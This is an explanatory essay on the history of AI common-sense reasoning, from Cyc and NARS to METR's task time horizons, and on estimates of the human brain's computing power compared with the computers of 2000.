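In 1994 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt saw a demonstration in which Cyc searched a small set of captioned pictures. For the request "someone relaxing" it found three men in beachwear holding surfboards, which required several steps of inference. It did much worse on simple questions that Pratt had brought. Cyc later had paying customers, including a hospital that used it to find patients for medical studies, but it never learned most of what it needed by reading.

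McCarthy shared Lenat's faith in logic, but said in 2004 that more axioms of the same kind would not produce human-level AI. He did not know what a machine would need to have built in before it could learn from books, and he warned that a program can learn only what it can represent. For Marta's trip, somebody at Cyc would have had to enter that strikes stop trains, fill buses and delay colleagues. People know many such things without noticing it until something goes wrong.

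### NARS, one logic for three kinds of inference

Pei Wang of Temple University thought that a machine should acquire such knowledge from experience. In *Artificial Intelligence: What It Is, and What It Should Be*, Wang (2006) defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited time and memory, and has to accept new tasks at any moment, respond in real time and learn from what happens. Wang would call a problem ordinary computing if the system had a method sure to find the best answer and enough time to run it. He accepted that induction cannot guarantee a true conclusion, but justified it as a way of adapting to experience.

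Wang's program NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, uses deduction, induction and abduction within one logic. Each statement has a frequency and a confidence, both between 0 and 1. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The confidence shows how much evidence there is, and with Wang's usual setting it equals w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. One observation therefore gives a confidence of 0.5, and nine give 0.9.

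The same few statements about strikes are enough for all three kinds of inference. The numbers in brackets are frequency and confidence.

| Inference | From | and | NARS concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Strike days are days without trains (0.9, 0.9) | Today is a strike day (1, 0.9) | Today is a day without trains (0.9, 0.73) |
| Abduction | Strike days are days without trains (0.9, 0.9) | Today is a day without trains (1, 0.9) | Today is a strike day (1, 0.42) |
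| Induction | Last Monday was a day without trains (1, 0.9) | Last Monday was a strike day (1, 0.9) | Strike days are days without trains (1, 0.45) |

In the deduction, NARS multiplies the two frequencies to get a frequency of 0.9, then multiplies that by both confidences to get a confidence of 0.73. In the abduction, the same product, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, measures the amount of evidence, so the confidence is 0.73/1.73, or 0.42. In the induction, the evidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or 0.45. A single abduction or induction can never produce a confidence above 0.5, because it counts as one observation at most. If another strike day also has no trains, NARS adds up the evidence and the confidence of the general rule rises from 0.45 to 0.62. If trains do run on a later strike day, the frequency falls, and the program keeps working despite the contradiction.

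This joins the three elegantly and shows why Marta was right to check the news before acting on her guess about a strike. But NARS still has to choose which two of its many beliefs to combine next. It gives each belief a priority that changes with use, so relevance depends on how beliefs have been used before. Wang and his colleagues have kept the project going for decades, and versions of NARS have controlled small robots and looked for hazards in street-camera footage, but none has come near a person's breadth of ability.

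### Layers, and a programme for coping with surprise

Marvin Minsky distrusted the idea of a single logic. In a 2004 article that followed a meeting on common sense, he, Push Singh and Aaron Sloman argued that a machine with human-level abilities would need many ways of thinking, and some way to detect when one of them wasn't working. They proposed a layered architecture in which the higher layers monitor and correct the lower ones.

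Marta's morning can illustrate the layers. She steps back from the platform edge by instinct and walks to platform 3 out of learned habit. She deliberates when she compares the bus with a taxi. In a reflective layer, she may notice that she has spent five minutes working out why there is no train, though she only needs another way to travel. In higher layers, she may remember that she tends to underestimate bus journeys, or worry about what her colleagues will think of her.

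For his doctoral thesis in 2005, the year before he died, Singh built part of the design. In a simulated world, two robots misunderstood each other's intentions while putting a table together, then corrected themselves. This demonstrated reflection, but the world was tiny and Singh had supplied the robots' knowledge by hand as short stories.

DARPA, the research agency of the American Defense Department, had more money for the same ambition. In 2002 it began a programme on "cognitive systems" under Ronald Brachman. The aim was to build systems that could reason with a large amount of knowledge, improve by learning from experience, explain themselves, take instruction, know their own abilities and respond sensibly to surprises. The programme's best-known project was CALO, an office assistant that several hundred researchers led by SRI International developed from 2003 to 2008. CALO sorted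 e-mail, prepared material for meetings and learned some of its user's preferences. Some of the people involved later founded Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought in 2010. Siri reached a huge public and succeeded commercially, but by Brachman's criteria it was a scientific disappointment. It mostly handled a fixed set of requests, such as setting an alarm or finding a restaurant, and usually answered requests its makers hadn't foreseen with a web search.

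### Know-how and bodies

Some critics thought that all these projects had taken the wrong approach from the start. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that everyday ability consists mainly of know-how, which people can't write down as facts and rules. With his brother Stuart, he described how a learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver goes by the feel of the car, without thinking. The experts whom knowledge engineers interviewed could recite the rules they had once learned, but Dreyfus thought they no longer used those rules.

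Dreyfus also argued that if a machine needs a rule to tell it which facts are relevant, it needs another rule to tell it when the first one applies, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a culture, which put them in situations that already make sense to them. This was a strong objection to Cyc but a weaker one to machines that learn, since a neural network can acquire a skill without anyone writing rules for it. Dreyfus knew this and criticised neural networks less, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared much of human life.

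Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, made a related case from engineering. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than to get from those animals to human language and reasoning, which suggested to Brooks that perception and movement were the hard part. Most robots of the 1980s built a detailed internal model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved, often very slowly. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through simple layers of behaviour. A low layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards something interesting. His robots sensed their surroundings again when they needed information, because Brooks held that the world was its own best model. This avoids much of the frame problem, since a robot that can see the suitcase doesn't have to deduce that it is still there.

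Brooks's approach worked well for small robots. One walked over rough ground on six legs, another collected empty drink cans from people's desks, and in 2002 his company iRobot began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner. But Marta can't look at a bus that hasn't arrived yet or at her colleagues' state of mind, so she has to represent them without seeing them. Nobody extended Brooks's layers of behaviour into a machine that could plan a trip. McCarthy expected any approach to human-level AI, whether or not it used logic, to face nonmonotonic reasoning and the other problems on his list.

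Bostrom faced a version of this criticism after he argued that machines might outsmart people within fifty years. Ellen Jenkins objected that he treated contact with the world as a trivial matter of cameras and robot arms, and that he had left out culture and emotion. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom replied that he had never meant a machine capable of only logical or abstract reasoning. He had outlined a way to copy the workings of the human brain, and such a copy would include whatever part emotion plays in thinking. Because brains work reliably with unreliable components, he also expected the copy to be less brittle than classical AI, which tends to stop working altogether when something is slightly wrong.

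Bostrom pointed out that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can still develop normal cognitive abilities, with far less sensory input than a computer can get from video cameras and microphones. This is good evidence that a mind doesn't need rich sensory input, but weaker evidence about machines in general, because those people have brains that evolved to control bodies. It supports Bostrom's case because he proposed to copy the human brain, but it would not have supported Lenat's.

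### Common sense learned from text

Given Marta's situation, a language model of 2026 will readily suggest that there may be a strike, recommend the bus and advise her to call her colleagues. The model learned these ideas from text in which people mentioned them in passing, not from axioms that someone entered.

Hector Levesque's Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, shows how suddenly this changed. It consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the program has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes, so the program can't find it from grammar alone. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models were getting about 90%.

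They were worse at elaboration tolerance. In 2024, when asked how a man and a goat could cross a river in a boat, some models still gave the many crossings needed in the traditional puzzle, which also has a wolf and a cabbage. Models that reason at length before answering mostly stopped making this mistake.

Wang's general plan has held up better than his logic. He wanted one general core that would pick a suitable tool for each problem, run it, monitor its progress and check the result. AI agents in 2026 work roughly this way, with a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, a calculator or a proof checker. But Wang expected the core to learn continually from its own experience, and current models mostly don't.

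### Longer tasks and messier ones

Answering a question about a cancelled train is easier than dealing with a whole day of problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to the second ability with its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve of success against length. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and a model usually finishes them much faster than the person did.

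METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements that November with tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In METR's original data, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. This doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%,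 but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For GPT-5, that would mean a horizon between about one hour and just over five.

A person who spends a whole day on a programming problem will make some wrong assumptions, find out why something failed and change the plan. A model that can do the same job can presumably do these things too, and it is hard to imagine a program from 2000 doing them. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and those in the standard set are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, so somebody has already bounded the situation, in McCarthy's terms.

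METR also tried some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't train a model on good judgement as easily as on code, because no program can check judgement.

Results from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of the company's research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

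Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison for a success rate of 80%. He finds that agents reach it on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times professionals who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. If so, the messiness of real work would account for a factor of only three or four. Naam is right that the benchmark times don't apply to office work, but OpenAI's agents doubled their success on the shorter tasks in seven months.

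The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. When tasks became twice as long, the success rate fell only from 46% to 35%. METR had found something similar with GPT-5. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A person who can do one two-hour programming task can usually do most others in the same field, so an employer can trust that person with an unfamiliar one. It is harder to know beforehand whether a model will succeed at an unfamiliar task.

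### Learning on the job, and with hands

DARPA's demand for a system that does better tomorrow than today remains hard to meet. METR warns that a two-hour task on its scale is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee learns the job within a few months, but a model with fixed weights largely can't build up that experience.

Brooks's emphasis on bodies also looks better than it did when language models first became popular, because training on text about kitchens turned out to be poor preparation for cleaning one. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. The robots had some common sense about where things go, partly from a model trained on text and pictures, but they worked slowly and still made mistakes that a child would not make.

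Later that year the company had its robots practise jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry, with people stepping in to correct them. Engineers collected the attempts and corrections and then retrained the model, so the robots learned from experience, but not while they worked. On some of the hardest jobs, the robots then did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often.

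## Estimating the computing power of a human brain

The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so people estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by asking how many operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does.

The brain doesn't execute instructions, so nobody could simply count them. People come closest to executing instructions when they do arithmetic on paper. In a Foresight Institute post quoting his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall rated this at about one operation every 100 seconds. By this standard a pocket calculator is far more powerful than a brain, so the standard must be wrong. Most estimators instead either compared a small part of the brain with a program that did the same job, or counted the brain's components and multiplied by how often each one acts.

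### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked for years on computer vision. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons (nerve cells), and a million fibres carry its output to the brain through the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there. Robot vision programs did the same thing, so Moravec knew roughly what it cost:

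- detecting one edge or movement takes about 100 instructions;
- a million detections, one for each fibre, take 100 million instructions;
- the retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS;
- the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. Moravec gave the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimetres and described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would occupy 0.05 cubic centimetres, making the brain only 30,000 times as large. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the ratio between 4,000 and 100,000. Moravec used 100,000, the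 top of that range.

Moravec could also have compared the brain and retina by their number of neurons or synapses instead of their volume. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina, which would lower the estimate to 10^12. It may have a million times as many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, which would raise the estimate to 10^15. Moravec preferred volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who later worked on the question with Bostrom, preferred to count neurons because the two tissues are built differently.

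Moravec thought the brain's memory capacity supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history. The match is poor evidence, because the one byte was a guess and the ratio in computers depends on what customers want to buy.

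### Bostrom's count of signals

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the brain's signals instead:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second

He rounded this to 10^17 and treated each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher, but it might be much lower because the brain seems highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He also considered whether a simulation would have to time signals more finely, which would raise the figure tenfold, but he did not increase his estimate because his other numbers already seemed too high.

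Bostrom's figure is about a thousand times Moravec's because it allows about a million operations a second for each neuron, rather than a thousand. Moravec conceded that a thousand was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure was for very efficient programs that would each do the work of about a thousand neurons without representing them individually, as an edge detector does for a patch of retina. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he described it as 100 million MIPS "of efficient computation".

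Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how much a shortcut like this can save. The V100, a processor used for neural networks, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of 200,000.

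Nobody can write the shortcut without knowing what the neurons are doing. In 1998 researchers knew this for much of the retina but not for the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the higher-level processing. Bostrom pointed out that if people can discover what these groups of neurons do only by first building a whole artificial brain, the shortcut will come too late to help them build it. A human-level machine might then be able to run on as little computing power as Moravec estimated, but the first one might need far more.

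### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec checked his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played at nearly the same level, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30. He therefore took the match as support for his estimate.

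The match supports Moravec's figure very little, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain used its computing power for chess. If Moravec's figure had been 10^16, the match would have implied an efficiency of about 1/3,000, which is no less believable for an organ that evolved to find food and deal with other people. The match might rule out a brain with less computing power than Deep Blue, but only if playing that well requires as much computing as Deep Blue used.

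In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Hall rated a top PC of about that time at 10^11 operations per second, roughly 1/30 of Deep Blue. By Moravec's reasoning, Kramnik's brain would then be worth about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, a thirtieth of the estimate based on Deep Blue's match nine years earlier. Human brains had presumably not changed that much, so the comparison measures how well people had learned to program chess.

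### What the brain's energy allows

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) estimated the brain's computing power from its energy use. The brain uses about 25 watts, and Merkle assumed that about 10 of these go to useful computation. He then calculated how much energy a nerve impulse uses.

Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. At each jump, a short stretch of fibre discharges and recharges like a capacitor. The energy stored is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage. With 9 × 10^-13 farads and 0.11 volts, this comes to about 5 × 10^-15 joules. A watt is one joule per second, so 10 watts can power about 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.

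To relate jumps to computation, Merkle estimated how far an impulse travels between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays the signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses. It travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so it passes through at most one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump. The brain could therefore perform about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second. If the signal passes through only ten synapses, the estimate falls to a tenth of that.

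Merkle compared this with two other estimates. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second gave him 10^16, and scaling up from the retina gave 10^12 to 10^14. He concluded that the brain's raw power lay between 10^13 and 10^16. His retina estimate is similar to Moravec's but rests on different assumptions. He assumed that the retina repeats its calculation 100 times a second rather than Moravec's ten, then multiplied by a much smaller ratio of brain to retina, and these differences partly cancel out.

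The brain's limited energy supply also undermines Bostrom's figure of 100 signals a second. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie of how much energy nerve impulses use. Lennie concluded that neurons in the cortex fire on average only about 0.16 times a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body does.

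With Lennie's firing rate, Bostrom's multiplication gives 4 × 10^14 operations per second, only four times Moravec's figure. Most of the thousandfold gap therefore comes from Bostrom's use of a firing rate that no brain could sustain, provided the simulation computes only when a signal arrives. A simpler simulation that updates all 5 × 10^14 synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived, would still need about 5 × 10^17 operations per second.

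### Kurzweil's and Hall's figures

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he called conservatively high. The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from his 2005 book, uses 10^16.

In that book Kurzweil also scaled up from parts of the brain, as Moravec had done. A program that located the source of a sound needed about 10^11 calculations a second. He assumed that this task occupied a thousandth of the brain, which gave 10^14 for the whole. He got 10^15 from a simulation of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's personality, he allowed a thousand calculations for each signal at a synapse, which gave an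 upper estimate of 10^19.

Hall estimated the brain's computing power by adding exponents instead of multiplying. His figures were up to 10^11 neurons, each with up to 10^4 connections and firing up to 10^2 times a second, so the exponents added up to 11 + 4 + 2 = 17. He reduced this to 16 because all three figures were maximums and no brain runs at full capacity all the time. He called 10^16 a "Kurzweil HEPP", for human-equivalent processing power.

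Hall's own best guess was the "Moravec HEPP" of 10^13.5, the middle of the two figures that, by his account, Moravec's books had given, 10^13 and 10^14. He also defined a "Minsky HEPP" of 10^11, the speed of a top PC in 2007, because Marvin Minsky kept insisting that existing computers were fast enough. That figure is based on Minsky's opinion that the missing part was the program, rather than on study of the brain.

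The estimates from Merkle's synapse count, Kurzweil and Hall are all about 10^16, but this agreement offers little reassurance because they multiplied much the same factors and their choices offset one another. Kurzweil used a tenth as many connections as Hall and twice the firing rate. Carlsmith points out that if this basic approach is wrong, none of the estimates that rely on it is a good guide.

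### Is the retina typical?

Moravec's method depends on the retina being a fair sample of the brain. Bostrom thought the method would, if anything, overestimate the brain's computing power. Finding edges is a simple and ancient task, so evolution has had plenty of time to make the retina efficient, and he saw no reason to expect more redundancy there than in the cortex. In a 2005 postscript he added that a similar calculation based on the early stages of hearing had also led to about 10^14. This is useful support, but hearing and vision both begin with fixed processing, from which we can learn little about how people plan a trip or understand a joke.

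The retina also does more than Moravec's programs did. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, adjusts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the retina's output in detail. Carlsmith estimates that these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 operations per second.

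He rightly gives these higher numbers little weight. The networks have to reproduce the exact pattern of impulses, which is harder than finding edges, and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can sort ten pictures a second into 1,000 categories, about as accurately as a person, using 10^10 operations per second. This is more impressive than edge detection and takes only ten times as much computing.

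Carlsmith also tried scaling up from this classifier. He had to guess how much of the visual cortex does the same job and how much larger the program would have to be to see as reliably as a person. Depending on these guesses, his estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He worried that the comparison might not make sense, and likened it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

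### Is one signal one operation?

An estimate based on counting signals doesn't depend on the retina, but it requires a figure for how many operations a computer needs to imitate each signal. In the simplest model, a signal arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a certain amount, and the neuron fires when the voltage passes a threshold. A computer can imitate the arrival of the signal with one addition.

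Real neurons may do more than this. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict the behaviour of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer neural network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 operations per second to run. For 10^11 neurons that would be 2 × 10^21, or 20 million times Moravec's estimate. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a small network with a single hidden layer was enough. But a system that takes a lot of computing to predict doesn't necessarily do that much useful computing itself. Hurricanes, for example, do none, though forecasters use supercomputers to predict them.

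There is also evidence that counting every signal overestimates the brain's computing power. Recordings from living brains show that about ten numbers can often summarize the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons. If only those numbers matter, a program could track them and ignore the individual neurons, much as Moravec hoped.

Nobody has settled the matter even for very simple animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's 2020 report, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing speed was not the main obstacle, since at Bostrom's rate of a million operations per second per neuron, the worm's neurons would need only about 300 MIPS, less than a good personal computer could do in 2000.

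### Does a machine have to work as hard as a brain?

All these estimates concern how much computing power would be enough, not how much is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when the only example is an old one across the same river. Counting the bricks in the old bridge may show that 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

The brain evolved under constraints that engineers don't share. It has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow from instructions in the genome and use slow, unreliable cells. Evolution could also only modify existing brains, not start again with a new design. Some of the brain's activity probably exists only to cope with these constraints, and a computer could leave it out. A person multiplying two long numbers also uses an enormous number of nerve impulses to do what a computer does in one operation.

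The brain could also be more efficient than a digital computer, since it may use chemical processes that are easy for cells but take a digital computer a lot of computation to imitate. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks almost as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. For those tasks, an estimate of how much computing power is enough would also be close to how much is necessary.

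Language models offer a rough test of such estimates. For each word or piece of a word it produces, GPT-3 does about one multiplication and one addition with each of its 175 billion weights. Producing ten words or pieces a second therefore takes about 3.5 × 10^12 operations per second, roughly 1/30 of Moravec's figure. GPT-3 is far from human-level, but it writes fluent prose, so at least one difficult human skill doesn't seem to need as much computing power as a whole brain.

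Training requires additional computation. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Moravec had expected something like this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into every robot. His figure of 100 million MIPS was for the robot's computer, and he made no comparable estimate of the total computation the factory would need for training.

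### Later estimates

After 2000, the published range widened. In 2005 the Blue Brain project set out to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in great biological detail, on a computer that performed 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Scaling up to the 10^11 neurons in his original estimate gives 2 × 10^20, so he may have counted only the cortex, which has fewer neurons.

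In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer so closely that the copy works in the same way. The computing it would take depends on how much detail the copy needs:

| Level of detail | What the computer updates | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections, 100 times a second | 10^15 |
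| Individual neurons and their signals | 10^15 connections, 1,000 times a second | 10^18 |
| Electrical state along each neuron's branches | 10^15 segments, 10,000 times a second | 10^22 |
| Chemistry inside the neurons | 10^18 chemical quantities, 10,000 times a second | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules, 10^15 times a second | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom called these numbers "quite debatable". The estimate for individual neurons doesn't quite match its assumptions, since 10 operations for each connection, 1,000 times a second, would make 10^19. According to AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects such estimates, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible. Those figures are much higher than Moravec's partly because the participants wanted to copy brains, not just build a machine that can do what people can do, which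 wouldn't require reproducing a brain's chemistry.

Carlsmith returned to that easier goal in 2020, after consulting more than 30 experts. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal to cover complications such as learning. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21.

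He got a rough upper limit from Landauer's principle, the result in physics that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This is not a strict limit on computing, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing bits. But the brain is far less efficient than even this limit assumes, since a nerve impulse uses more than a million times the minimum energy on each of Merkle's one-millimetre jumps.

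AI Impacts based its estimate on communication. It treated the brain as a network and estimated that signals cross its connections 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 times a second. Leading supercomputers perform about 500 to 600 operations for each connection they can cross in a similar test, which suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second for the brain. This assumes that evolution produced the same balance between communication and calculation as computer designers do. Sandberg warns more generally in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that one processor operation may not correspond to one operation of another kind.

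Moravec's estimate of 10^14 has held up better than his argument for it. It falls within Carlsmith's range and is close to the result of Bostrom's calculation when a realistic firing rate is used. But Carlsmith found no consensus among neuroscientists, and the measurements that might produce one are still difficult. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since the 2008 roadmap and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with electrodes had risen from a few hundred to several thousand. That is still fewer than one in ten million of the neurons in a human brain.

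| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy used per nerve impulse | 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses × impulses | 10^16 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Neurons × synapses × signals × bits | 10^17, as an upper figure |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Neurons × connections × calculations | 2 × 10^16 |
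| Kurzweil, 2005 | Program for locating sounds, scaled up | 10^14 |
| Hall, 2007 | Neurons × connections × firings, reduced for idle time | 10^16 |
| Hall, 2007 | Average of Moravec's figures | 10^13.5 |
| Minsky's view, as Hall put it in 2007 | Speed of a top PC | 10^11 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying a brain, from individual neurons down to their chemistry | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| AI Impacts | Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
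| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals at synapses × 1 to 100 operations | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Minimum energy for erasing a bit | 7 × 10^21, as a rough ceiling |

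## The gap between the brain estimates and the machines of 2000

Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* put typical estimates of the brain's processing power at 100 million to 100 billion MIPS, or 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure matches Moravec's estimate and the upper one matches Bostrom's own from 1998. Dividing them by the speeds of the computers of 2000 gives the gap:

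| Computer in 2000 | Operations per second | Too slow by, at 10^14 | Too slow by, at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good personal computer | 10^9 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Best supercomputer | 10^13 | 10 | 10,000 |

The machine speeds are approximate. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of equations, a test called Linpack. TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001* gives 4.9 × 10^12 operations per second for IBM's ASCI White. The machine's theoretical maximum was about 12 × 10^12, so Bostrom's 10^13 lies between the two. Linpack also counts only arithmetic on long decimal numbers, while MIPS count instructions of every kind. The brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so a factor of two or three in the machine speeds matters little.

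### Why the price mattered more than the record

On these figures, one more generation of supercomputers would reach the lower estimate. Moravec expected that too, but he didn't think anyone would use such a machine to imitate a person. He saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar computer to develop "one ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive real ones were available and supercomputers had urgent work in physics that no person could do. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for their "brains".

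The history of AI research supported him. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The first AI centres had owned some of the largest computers of their day. Their funding then fell, the number of research groups grew, and researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. By the mid-1980s many had their own workstations, which cost about $10,000 and were roughly as fast as the shared machines of the 1960s. In 1990 a 1-MIPS personal computer cost $1,000 and researchers didn't need anything cheaper, so the speed of their machines began to rise, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

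Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines in return for publicity. At chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at 3 million MIPS, 6,000 times the power available to an ordinary AI program a year later. So companies would tie up an expensive machine when they benefited from doing so, which was rare in the 1990s.

### Extrapolating to a date

If price is what matters, the relevant gap is the personal computer's, a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings (2^17 is 131,072). At 18 months each, these would take about 25 years, until 2025. But the date depends heavily on which doubling time continues, and Moravec reported three: two years in the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and apparently 12 months in the late 1990s.

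| Doubling time | A PC reaches 10^14 | A PC reaches 10^17 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2033 | 2053 |

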